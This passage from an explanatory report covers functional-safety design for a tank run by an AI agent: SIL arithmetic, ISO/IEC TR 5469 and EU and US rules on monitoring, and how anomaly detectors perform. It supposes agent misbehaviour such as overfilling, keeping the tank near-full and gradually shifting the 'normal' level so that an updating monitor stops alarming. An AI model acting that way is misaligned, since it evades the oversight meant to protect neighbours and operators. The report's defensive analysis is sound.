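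If the safety function depends on the radio link, the link's downtime must also be added to this sum. If the link is down 1% of the time and the pump keeps running during outages, the function fails on about 1% of demands even if the other equipment never fails. That alone would rule out SIL 2. If storms both fill the tank and cut the link, the function fails on a larger share of demands. It is therefore better to put the safety sensor, the logic and the contactor at the tank and use the link only for reporting.

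### Why extra sensors help less than expected

Designers often use several sensors and a voting rule. In one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can trigger the safe state. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* notes that this is typically safer than a single sensor, but that one very reliable sensor with good self-tests can be better. In two-out-of-three voting, two of the three sensors must agree, so one that wrongly reads high cannot stop the pump on its own.

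If sensors failed independently, voting would be extremely effective. But some failures have a common cause, such as the same calibration mistake or the same frost. Engineers call the share of such failures β. Leaving out repair time, the 61508 Association's formula for one-out-of-two voting becomes

(1 − β)² × (λT)² ÷ 3 + β × λT ÷ 2,

where λ is each sensor's rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the proof-test interval. The first part is the chance that both sensors have failed separately, and the second is the chance that one cause has disabled both. For two-out-of-three voting, the formula is the same without the division by 3. The table applies it to the tank's sensor with 90% diagnostic coverage.

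| Sensors | Risk reduction if all failures are independent | Risk reduction if β is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 460 times | 460 times |
| Two, either can stop the pump | 160,000 times | 3,000 times |
| Three, two must agree | 52,000 times | 2,900 times |

With a β of 15%, common causes account for about 99% of the remaining failure probability for two sensors. A second sensor of the same kind cannot improve the result by more than a factor of 1 ÷ β, or about 7, however reliable each sensor is. The result for three sensors is slightly optimistic because IEC 61508 raises β by half for two-out-of-three voting, which would reduce the last figure to about 2,000.

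Hauge and colleagues recommend the 15% figure for process transmitters, in place of the 6% in an earlier handbook. In their records, 32 of 112 hidden transmitter failures belonged to events that affected more than one device. Nine level transmitters failed because they used the wrong measuring principle for their vessels, and another two had wrong values in their data sheets. The rates varied greatly between installations, so 15% is only a starting point, but it suggests that many older calculations were too optimistic.

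A float switch would protect the tank better than a second identical gauge, because it works on a different principle from the existing gauge. The switch and the gauge could still fail from a common cause, for example if the same technician makes the same mistake on both. Hauge and colleagues attribute 35% of common-cause problems in level transmitters to operation, maintenance and modifications.

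### How much credit does an ordinary control system get?

Many plants program protective actions into their ordinary control systems. IEC 61511 limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for these actions. The first edition required the claim to be less than tenfold, and the current edition allows up to tenfold, as Ed Marszal explains in a Kenexis podcast. His example is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow of liquid drops, the control system turns the burners down to a minimum so that the tubes don't melt. The plant can claim a tenfold risk reduction for this if it documents and tests the arrangement.

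The limit is 10 because SIL 1 begins there. An owner who claims more is claiming the performance of a safety system, and must design the control system to the standard. Without the limit, an owner could claim SIL 1 for software that nobody had specified, tested or protected from casual changes as the standard requires.

A plant shouldn't claim even the tenfold credit for a control loop whose own failure started the event, because a flow transmitter that caused the problem by reading wrongly won't recover in time to detect it. The current edition also allows at most two items in one accident scenario to depend on the ordinary control system. In the furnace, the faulty flow loop, the temperature alarm and the burner turndown could all run through that system, which would exceed the limit.

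Suppose the tank's owner adds a script that watches the level and alerts an operator when the AI agent seems to be overfilling the tank. Under these rules, the script can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, because it wasn't designed to IEC 61511. With its own gauge, it might reduce overflows from one in 11 years to one in 114. If it reads the same gauge as the agent, it can't be credited with reducing overflows that begin with a stuck gauge. It must also be fast enough. The monitor with 10-minute readings would miss 73% of the fastest fills, so it would reduce the risk from those fills by a factor of only 1.4.

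To limit overflows to one in 1,000 years, the owner needs a separate safety function. IEC 61511 requires it to be independent enough that faults in the ordinary control system can't disable it. The sensor and contactor in the calculation above would reduce the risk by a factor of about 91, just over the required 88, if they were separate from the agent's gauge and contactor. Sharing the contactor to save money would be a mistake, because an agent that learned to switch the pump every few minutes could wear out the device meant to stop it.

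### What the guidance on AI adds

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 do not cover AI, and some functional safety standards forbid it. The main international guidance, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, classifies uses of AI by how they are connected to the safety function. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible case at the tank |
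|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions in the safety-related system | A neural network judges the level from a camera and stops the pump |
| A2 | Supports that system without making decisions | A model checks the safety gauge for drift |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the system | A model helps engineers to write the shutdown logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | The agent's choices determine how often the water reaches 8 metres |
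| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Fixed controls keep the agent from raising the demand on the safety function |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, which includes simple formulas that engineers can check line by line. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report was published. Deep neural networks usually fall into Class II or III.

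An AI agent that runs a pump is probably at level C, even if a conventional safety function protects the tank, because the agent affects how often that function has to act. If the agent's model is in Class III, TR 5469 offers no accepted way to assess it at that level. Level D is the only level at which the existing standards apply to every class of AI. It is also the only level at which an agent may keep learning during operation. An owner who wants to use an opaque agent therefore has a strong reason to restrict it with fixed limits as well as a final shutdown.

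TR 5469 describes two main ways to protect a machine from its AI with conventional equipment. A monitor can switch to a fallback, or a supervisor can keep the AI's commands within limits. If the limits are too tight, the AI merely imitates the limiter and the benefits of using AI disappear. Fixed limits also work poorly for slow or heavy machinery because they don't change with the machine's state. The monitor must switch while the fallback can still reach a safe state, so it has to allow for the machine's momentum.

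A human supervisor may not solve the problem. In one of the report's examples, an autonomous car is driving slowly because of black ice that the driver doesn't know about. The driver can't understand why the car is so slow and takes over, even though the car has better information.

TR 5469 contains only guidance, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool, and is meant for use alongside existing standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* became an official project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, was last recorded as a committee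 draft, with comments closing on 11 April 2026. Designers can use the drafts to prepare, but they can't yet claim compliance with a finished standard.

### Do failure rates describe a learned model?

The calculations above assume that a part is about equally likely to fail in any hour. Engineers can estimate its failure rate by counting failures in similar parts. For example, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) compiles failure rates from field experience with sensors, logic units and valves.

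A learned model makes mistakes for different reasons. It may handle every ordinary day correctly and fail whenever the inflow follows a pattern that was absent from its training data. The error rate then depends on how often that pattern occurs, which can change with the weather or a new housing estate. A proof test with familiar inputs would not reveal this problem. Three copies of the same model would all make the same mistake, so for such errors β is 100% and voting among them does not help. Voting may work better with models that different teams train on different data and sensors, but the designers need to show that the models' errors differ.

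A long trial doesn't easily fill the gap. If a system runs for some number of hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on its hourly failure rate is about 3 divided by that number. The 2,000 hours of data-centre cooling without a violation, described earlier, therefore rule out only rates above about one violation in four weeks. To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, an agent would need to run for 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years on a single machine. A fleet could collect those hours faster. But TR 5469 warns that such statistics hold only if the test conditions are similar enough to those in operation, and test conditions by definition don't include unfamiliar inputs.

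Many of the standards' methods for systematic failures need a specification that engineers can trace through the design, which makes them hard to apply to a learned model's mistakes. In a learned model, training data largely replace the specification, and new examples meant to correct one behaviour can alter others. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, describes a "gap" between AI development and the methods that safety standards recommend. It concludes that designers will need other arguments to show that AI systems are safe.

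The contrast with hardware is only partial, because Hauge and colleagues' failure records also include human mistakes such as wrong data sheets and poor calibration. Engineers still use the resulting rates because similar equipment, staff and procedures tend to produce similar mistakes. There is much less reason to expect a learned model's errors next year to resemble last year's, particularly after retraining.

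### When an independent conventional layer is enough

A plant can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping AI out of the safety function. For the tank, the best approach is a separate level sensor and contactor, which can stop the pump without any information about how the agent works. Engineers can calculate their reliability, and an inspector can test them by raising the float.

The agent still affects how often the tank overflows, however. The target of one overflow in 1,000 years assumed that the controls would endanger the tank only once in 11 years. Suppose instead that the agent saves electricity by keeping the tank nearly full, and triggers the safety function every month. Any hidden fault in the sensor or contactor would then probably cause an overflow within weeks, before the yearly proof test could find it. The tank would overflow about once in 46 years, even though the safety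 equipment was just as reliable. An owner should therefore count how often the safety function acts and treat an increase as a warning about the agent.

The approach also needs a simple sensor that measures the hazard. Tanks, boilers and pressure vessels usually have one, but a simple switch can't detect a person underneath a car. A driverless taxi has to interpret data from cameras, radar or other sensors, and if a neural network does this, the AI is again part of the safety function, at level A1. A second network could check the first, but under TR 5469 designers should justify how independent the two are.

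Engineers can sometimes change the machine so that a simple sensor is enough. For example, a factory can put a robot behind a fence and fit a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. The safety function then has to detect only an open gate, not a person, and engineers can assess it with ordinary failure rates. But the robot can no longer work alongside people, which may have been the reason for buying it.

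## What do laws and official guidance require operators to be able to see?

A functional safety standard specifies how reliable a plant's level sensor should be once someone has decided that the plant needs one. Some regulators also prescribe what must be measured. The most specific rules come from nuclear power, pipelines and aviation, where people had already caused serious accidents by losing track of what a machine was doing. The newer laws on autonomous machines and AI are much vaguer.

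### A fixed list for nuclear plants

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.97* (1977) already covered the instruments that nuclear plant operators need during an accident to tell whether safety systems are working. According to IEEE (2002), an engineering society with its own standard on the subject, Three Mile Island led to a more rigorous approach. One result was a revised *Regulatory Guide 1.97* (1983), which lists the variables a control room should display and the range each instrument should cover. These are some of its entries for boiling-water reactors.

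| Variable | Range the instrument should cover | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Water level in the reactor vessel | Bottom of the core support plate to the top of the vessel, or to the centre of the main steam line if that is lower | 1 |
| Pressure in the reactor cooling system | 0 to 1,500 pounds per square inch | 1 |
| Pressure in the containment building | Slightly below atmospheric to 3 times the design pressure for concrete, or 4 times for steel | 1 |
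| Position of containment isolation valves | Closed or not closed | 1 |
| Level in the condensate storage tank | Top to bottom | 3 |

Category 1 covers the variables that most directly show whether a safety function is working. Instruments for these variables need a continuous display, standby power and a second channel, and must still read accurately after an earthquake. Category 3 instruments, which mostly provide backup information, can be good-quality commercial equipment.

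The guide's general rules address several of the failures described earlier. Sensors should measure a variable directly where practicable, and an indirect measurement is acceptable only if analysis shows it is unambiguous. The lamp at Three Mile Island would not meet this rule, because it showed a command instead of the valve's position. Instruments should also stay on scale throughout an accident, with overlapping ranges if one instrument can't cover the whole span. The transmitter at Texas City went off scale long before the tower overflowed. If two channels disagree in a way that could mislead operators, the plant should add a third channel or measure a different variable with a known relationship to the first.

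The guide is less demanding about accuracy. It leaves designers to work out the accuracy and response time of many instruments, and it accepts readings within a factor of 2 of the true value for some radiation monitors. That margin is reasonable because such a monitor may have to cover a range of several powers of ten, and operators mainly need to know the scale of a release.

The condensate tank is the listed item most like the example tank, and it is in the lowest category because its level is only supporting information. The example tank's level determines whether harm follows, so by the guide's logic that tank would belong in category 1, with two gauges that read all the way to the rim and some way to tell which is right when their readings differ.

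Regulatory Guide 1.97 isn't binding, and a plant may propose another method. The NRC's *Guidance on Application of Regulatory Guide 1.97* (2015), a draft for NRC reviewers, describes the regulations behind it. One requires the control room to show and record the pressure, water level, hydrogen and radiation inside the containment building, and releases of radioactive noble gases. Another requires instruments to cover the ranges expected in an accident. Plants licensed before June 2006 committed to the guide's full list, so in practice they must justify any departure from it. The NRC has accepted some departures. For example, boiling-water reactors may omit the core thermometers that the 1983 list included as a second way to check the water level, because the NRC never finished deciding whether to require them.

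In 2006 the NRC replaced the list with criteria for choosing variables, and its *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) announced a further revision. Criteria can fit any design, whereas a list fits only the kinds of reactor its writers knew. But a list is easy to inspect against, and criteria depend on an analyst picking the right variables. AI agents run machines too different for any single list to cover.

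### Pipeline screens and aircraft positions

US pipeline rules require companies to check that control-room screens match the equipment in the field, but contain little about which variables the screens should display. Congress ordered the rules in 2006, after the NTSB studied accidents in which controllers missed signs of a leak on their screens. The federal pipeline regulator issued them in December 2009.

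| Check | When |
|---|---|
| Compare displays with the field equipment they represent | When a company adds or moves equipment, or makes another change that affects safety |
| Find safety-related points that the system has stopped reading, that have disabled alarms, that gave false alarms, or that have shown a manually entered value for too long | Every month |
| Verify alarm settings and descriptions | Every calendar year, at most 15 months apart |
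| Test any backup control system and the communication plan for manual operation | Every calendar year, at most 15 months apart |

The monthly check would suit machines run by AI agents, because the software that receives a value cannot distinguish a measurement from a number that somebody typed in or that a program filled in from memory, as the hotel controller does. The comparison of displays with equipment has a more serious limit, because it can confirm that a screen repeats what the transmitter sends but not that the transmitter is right, so the transmitter at Texas City could have passed.

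Companies did not have to comply until 2011 or later, too late for San Bruno and Marshall. Those two accidents helped prompt a further rule in 2022, which does set numerical limits. Operators must treat an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes as a possible rupture and, on newly built large pipelines, close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The 30-minute limit would have made no difference at Marshall, where the delay came before anyone identified the rupture. The pressure-loss threshold might have helped, although the staff there thought they had an explanation for the lost pressure.

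After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted a standard for tracking large passenger aeroplanes over oceans. The airline must obtain an aeroplane's position at least every 15 minutes if air traffic control does not. At 900 kilometres an hour, an aeroplane covers 225 kilometres in that time. A second standard requires new heavy aeroplanes in distress to transmit their position automatically every minute, which reduces the distance to 15 kilometres. ICAO's standards bind airlines through national law.

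These intervals determine how large an area rescuers have to search, but they are far too long to help anyone on the ground prevent a crash. If an owner used the 15-minute interval for the example tank, the readings would show when it overflowed but would come too late to prevent it.

### What the supervisor of an autonomous machine must receive

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains a rare legal duty written for supervisors of self-running machines. The duty covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse trucks. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and excludes cars, ships and aircraft.

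Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", which lets a person watch it remotely and order it only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. While the function is active, the supervisor must have a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area. The machine must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that requires intervention. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

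The regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", which seems to conflict with the last requirement. The sensible reading is that the connection and alerts must work whenever the machine runs, but the person may look away. The text doesn't specify how fresh or accurate the view must be. A video picture may look complete but be 10 seconds late, and a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time. The alerts are also limited, because a machine can warn only of situations that its sensors can distinguish from normal ones.

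Another clause allows the supervisor to give orders only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This is a good rule for starting a machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor would most want one. Other clauses reduce the danger by requiring that the machine's own control system perform the safety functions even when a supervisor gives orders, and that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation.

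The regulation comes closer to setting a deadline for remotely driven machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time". This works much like the heartbeat described earlier. The manufacturer chooses the time.

The regulation also requires machines to log interventions and new versions of safety software, and to keep this log for five years after each upload. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for a year. Both records are kept only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation, not to help a supervisor during operation. The second record covers the safety systems' decisions, not an AI agent's ordinary choices, so an investigator who wanted to know why an agent kept a tank nearly full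 might find nothing about it in either log.

The pump at the example tank is also machinery, but it doesn't move, so the supervisory function does not apply to it. The general rules require only the indicators needed for safe operation, placed where the operator can read them. An unattended pump can therefore run with far less supervision than a warehouse truck, even though its operator may be an hour's drive away.

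### Logs and human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broader requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. They must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's page on Article 12. Article 14 requires a design that lets people monitor the system, notice when it behaves abnormally, stop it safely and stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much.

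Organisations that use a high-risk system, known in the law as deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Their other duties include keeping the logs under their control for at least six months, monitoring the system, and suspending its use if it may endanger health or safety, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

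The European Union's high-risk AI rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the earlier date could apply to the tank.

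It is less clear whether an agent that runs the pump counts as a safety component. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Under its introductory notes, AI intended solely for tasks such as automation or performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function. A vendor could cite that note to argue that an agent that saves electricity is not high-risk. A neighbour whose house had flooded could respond that the agent meets the second half of the definition, which depends only on the consequences of failure. The neighbour's argument seems stronger if the agent can overfill the tank, and weaker if an independent float switch stops the pump. Under the vendor's reading, the agent might not need logs or human oversight, even though an AI monitor that watches the water level would.

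The Omnibus also exempts many existing systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties start, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Further units of the same type and model get the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include those at some waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. But a private operator could install a pump controller in 2031 that first went on sale in 2027 and owe none of these duties. Retraining can change an AI agent's behaviour considerably, and companies and regulators will probably disagree about when that counts as a significant change of design.

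### How the two European laws fit together

A machine with an AI safety component would originally have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. The European Union has now moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on logs, human oversight, accuracy and risk management, as well as the manufacturer's duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

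Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because it takes AI that protects workers out of the direct scope of rules written for AI. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. This account is fair for manufacturers, since the Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

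The critics have a stronger case on the duties of deployers, who use the machines. Those duties are in Article 26, which is not on the list of articles that the Commission must carry over. A manufacturer may therefore have to build a warehouse robot that a competent person can oversee, while no equivalent EU rule on AI requires the warehouse to appoint such a person. The Machinery Regulation allows member states to set their own rules to protect people who use machinery, so national law could fill the gap, though perhaps differently in each country.

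The change seems to affect only AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. An AI safety component in a public water supply is high-risk because of its use, so on a plain reading the AI Act, including Article 26, still applies to it in full. Two identical pumps with the same software could therefore come under different rules if one fills a town's reservoir and the other fills a factory's cooling tank.

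### Advice from nine security agencies

The most direct advice on AI in plants and utilities is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published it in December 2025. They advise operators to log and monitor the inputs and outputs of every AI component, and to record the AI under a different identity from people and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether the agent or a technician switched on a pump.

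Operators should also set safe bounds for equipment and decide in advance the thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The agencies suggest checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what staff can see and hear. At an unstaffed tank, operators have only the extra sensors for this check.

The agencies also want operators to know how many false alarms to expect and how that number compares with the number of real events. For the tank, a monitor that checks a reading every 5 minutes and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe readings would raise about 105 false alarms a year. If the agent and its pump controls endanger the tank once in 11 years, only about one alarm in 1,200 is real. Staff would soon learn to ignore such a monitor, yet a vendor could advertise it as 99.9% accurate. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor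 could raise no more than one false alarm in 1.2 million readings.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Applied strictly, this would be unworkable for many of the agents described earlier. If an agent adjusts the pump every 5 minutes, somebody has to approve 288 commands a day and will probably stop reading them. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies offer a better approach, in which people step in at chosen points, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. This works only if a person has enough time to step in, and in the tank example there is barely enough.

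The guidance is firmer about large language models, stating that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. This advice holds for now. Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but a better model still doesn't come with the failure data that a safety function needs.

Another recommendation is to send data out of the plant's network without giving outside software lasting access to the network. This works for a monitor, which only has to read the data. But a cloud-based agent that commands a pump needs access to the network, so an owner who follows the advice would have to run the agent on site.

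### Which rules bind, and which give numbers

| Rule | Legal force | Numbers it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 1.97 | Advisory, although older plants committed to its list | The range of each listed instrument |
| US pipeline rules | Binding | Intervals between checks, a pressure-loss threshold and a time limit for closing valves |
| ICAO tracking standards | Binding through national law | A position every 15 minutes, or every minute in distress |
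| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Log retention of one and five years |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Log retention of at least six months |
| Guidance from the nine agencies | Voluntary | None for monitoring, except in a fictional example |

Even the fictional example, about an AI that predicts generator failures, omits the most useful number, a target for false alarms. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but specifies only that false alarms be "rare".

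For autonomous and AI-run machines, the binding numbers in the table cover how long to keep records, not how soon a supervisor must know that something is wrong. Airliners can share one reporting interval because they fly at similar speeds, but no single interval could suit both a robot arm, which can injure someone in a fraction of a second, and a large reservoir, which may take days to overflow. This justifies part of the difference between the rules. However, a law could require each operator to calculate the process safety time and show that measurements arrive early enough to act within that time, and none of the European provisions described here does so explicitly. The tank's owner could keep every log for the required period and still read the gauge too rarely to prevent an overflow.

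## How well do anomaly detectors work on industrial data?

An anomaly detector learns a machine's normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when new readings differ from them. This is appealing for monitoring an AI agent because nobody has to list in advance what the agent might do wrong. Researchers have tested these detectors mostly on recordings of staged cyberattacks. The attacks are a fair substitute for agent misbehavior in one respect, because a wrongly opened valve has the same physical effect whether an intruder or an agent opened it.

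### From readings to an alarm

Most industrial detectors use a model trained on data from normal operation to predict each reading from earlier ones. The detector subtracts each prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual. If the tank's last reading was 5.00 metres and the net inflow is normally 0.02 cubic metres per second, the model predicts 5.12 metres five minutes later. A reading of 5.30 metres gives a residual of 0.18 metres.

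The detector next compares the residual with those that are usual in normal operation. For one sensor, it can divide by the standard deviation. For several, it can use the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how residuals normally vary together. The square of this distance is

(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

where r is the list of current residuals, μ is their normal average and Σ is a table of their variances and covariances. Suppose the tank had two gauges whose residuals had a correlation of 0.9. If both residuals are two standard deviations too high, the squared distance is 4.2. If one is two standard deviations too high and the other two too low, it is 80, because the gauges hardly ever disagree like that.

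Finally, the detector turns the distance into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designers often choose the threshold so that a fixed share of the normal training data, such as 1%, scores above it. Using a single score for the whole plant helps limit false alarms. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025), a study of water networks, warns that separate limits on each sensor can push the overall false-alarm rate far above the intended rate. With ten independent sensors and a 5% limit on each, at least one alarm would go off in about 40% of safe moments.

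### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on single readings can miss a small fault for a long time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations instead. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the usual rule:

next sum = max(0, current sum + residual − δ).

The allowance δ stops the sum from growing during normal operation. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold, as with the running score in Lubenia and Banerjee's algorithm.

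A CUSUM can be much more sensitive than a plain limit. The table compares a limit of three standard deviations with a CUSUM that has a δ of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 5 standard deviations. It assumes that the residuals are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Average number of readings until an alarm | Plain limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 740 | 930 |
| Every residual shifts by half a standard deviation | 161 | 38 |
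| Every residual shifts by four standard deviations | 1.2 | 2 |

At the tank's 5-minute intervals, CUSUM would detect the small fault after about 3 hours instead of 13. But it would usually need one more reading to detect the large fault, and that 5-minute wait is almost a third of the 16.7 minutes between the alarm level and the rim. A monitor can run both tests together, but it would raise more false alarms.

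### The test beds and how researchers score detectors

Much of the evidence comes from three test beds. iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, recorded the SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution) data on real equipment. HAI combines real industrial equipment with a simulation of power generation. Most of the figures below come from *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Other versions of HAI have fewer variables.

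| | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Six-stage water treatment | Three-stage water distribution | Boiler, turbine and water treatment |
| Variables | 51 | 123 | 86 |
| Normal recording | 7 days | 14 days | About 10 days |
| Recording with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | About 3 days |
| Share of test readings under attack | 12% | 6% | 4% |

One SWaT attack resembles the danger in the example tank. The attackers force open an inlet valve that should be closed, and a tank overflows. Woo and colleagues show that their detector flagged the process continuously from about 80 seconds into the attack, which lasted roughly 950 seconds. The example tank's gauge would have sent about three readings in that time.

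Researchers usually report precision, the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, and recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For years, many researchers also applied point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the alarms.

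Point adjustment gives a detector credit for an entire attack if it flags any reading during that attack. This is reasonable because one alarm may be enough for an operator to respond, but it makes long attacks easy to detect by chance. A program that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one reading in an attack that lasts 600 readings. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reproduced an earlier result in which random scores reach an F1 of 0.89 with point adjustment. The convention also gives full credit for an alarm in the last minute of an attack, when the tank may already have overflowed.

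This trick works less well on newer measures, but Lyu found that researchers can still inflate scores on some of them by running a detector several times and reporting only the best run. With one popular measure, the best of three random attempts came close to the best real detector on a quarter of the test series.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data and choose the threshold. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simple statistical method that flags readings that don't fit the usual correlations. Its F1 on SWaT is 0.23 in the comparison by Woo and colleagues, 0.76 in *Anomaly Detection for Sparse and Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Latent SDEs* by Uray, Graf and colleagues (2026), and 0.81 in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026).

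Many of the attacks are also easy to detect. AUC, a common measure of detection, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested a rule that measures only how far any single channel's average is from its normal value, and the rule reached an AUC of 0.988 on SWaT. On the attacks in WADI and HAI that this rule missed, two well-known neural detectors, USAD and TranAD, scored only 0.30 to 0.48, which is worse than guessing. These networks learn to reproduce normal readings, but a flexible network may reproduce a faulty combination just as accurately, leaving almost no residual. The paper's own detector, which estimates how likely a combination of readings is, scored 0.80 and 0.85 on the same attacks, although only 19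 time windows in WADI contained such attacks.

### When normal behaviour changes

How well a threshold works depends on how closely the training data match later operation. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with saved residuals from five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. They scaled the residuals by Mahalanobis distance and set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. The table shows the results on SWaT, and the results when they kept updating what counted as normal.

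| Detector | Normal readings flagged, original threshold | Attack readings flagged, original threshold | Normal readings flagged, with updates | Attack readings flagged, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 79.6% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 35.1% |
| FuSAGNet | 79.2% | 94.6% | 1.4% | 71.2% |
| TranAD | 78.3% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| NSIBF | 80.3% | 94.1% | 4.7% | 40.2% |
| GeCo | 1.3% | 68.8% | 1.2% | 5.2% |

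With the original threshold, four detectors caught over 93% of attack readings but also flagged about 80% of normal ones. One of them, GDN, was 1.2 times as likely to flag a reading during an attack as in normal operation, so an alarm from it was very weak evidence of an attack. The fifth detector, GeCo, was 53 times as likely. This difference shows that the problem depends on the detector as well as the data, though the study doesn't establish what had changed in the plant.

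The obvious remedy is to update the baseline for normal operation. Shi and colleagues recalculated the average and spread of the residuals every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. They paused the updates when more than 20% of the previous hour's readings were unusually high, in case an attack was under way. They also devised a way to check whether an update was needed without labelled attacks. The check divides each hour's median score by the score expected in normal operation, then takes the median of these hourly ratios. A result below 3 means that the original baseline still fits, and a result above 10 suggests that it needs updating.

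The check flagged seven of the 15 combinations of detector and data set for updating. Updating improved four of the seven, including three on WADI whose AUC rose by 0.20 to 0.34, and made the other three slightly worse. It reduced accuracy for all eight combinations that the check did not flag.

| Policy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 |
| Always update | 0.759 |
| Update only where the check advises it | 0.809 |

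Updating everything achieved very little, because the losses nearly cancelled the gains. The main danger is that the detector treats an anomaly as normal after an update. One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours, so it could fill most of the 12-hour window. It also supplied about 70% of the attack readings that counted in the test. With ordinary hourly updates, FuSAGNet's AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.709, but pausing the updates during alarms raised it to 0.920. GeCo's AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518 with or without the pauses.

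An AI agent could cause the same problem more slowly. If it gradually raised the tank's usual level from 5 to 7.5 metres over several months, a monitor that kept updating would come to treat 7.5 metres as normal. The monitor still needs updates, because without them it may raise constant false alarms after engineers legitimately retrain the agent. A person should therefore approve each update, and the 8-metre alarm should stay fixed.

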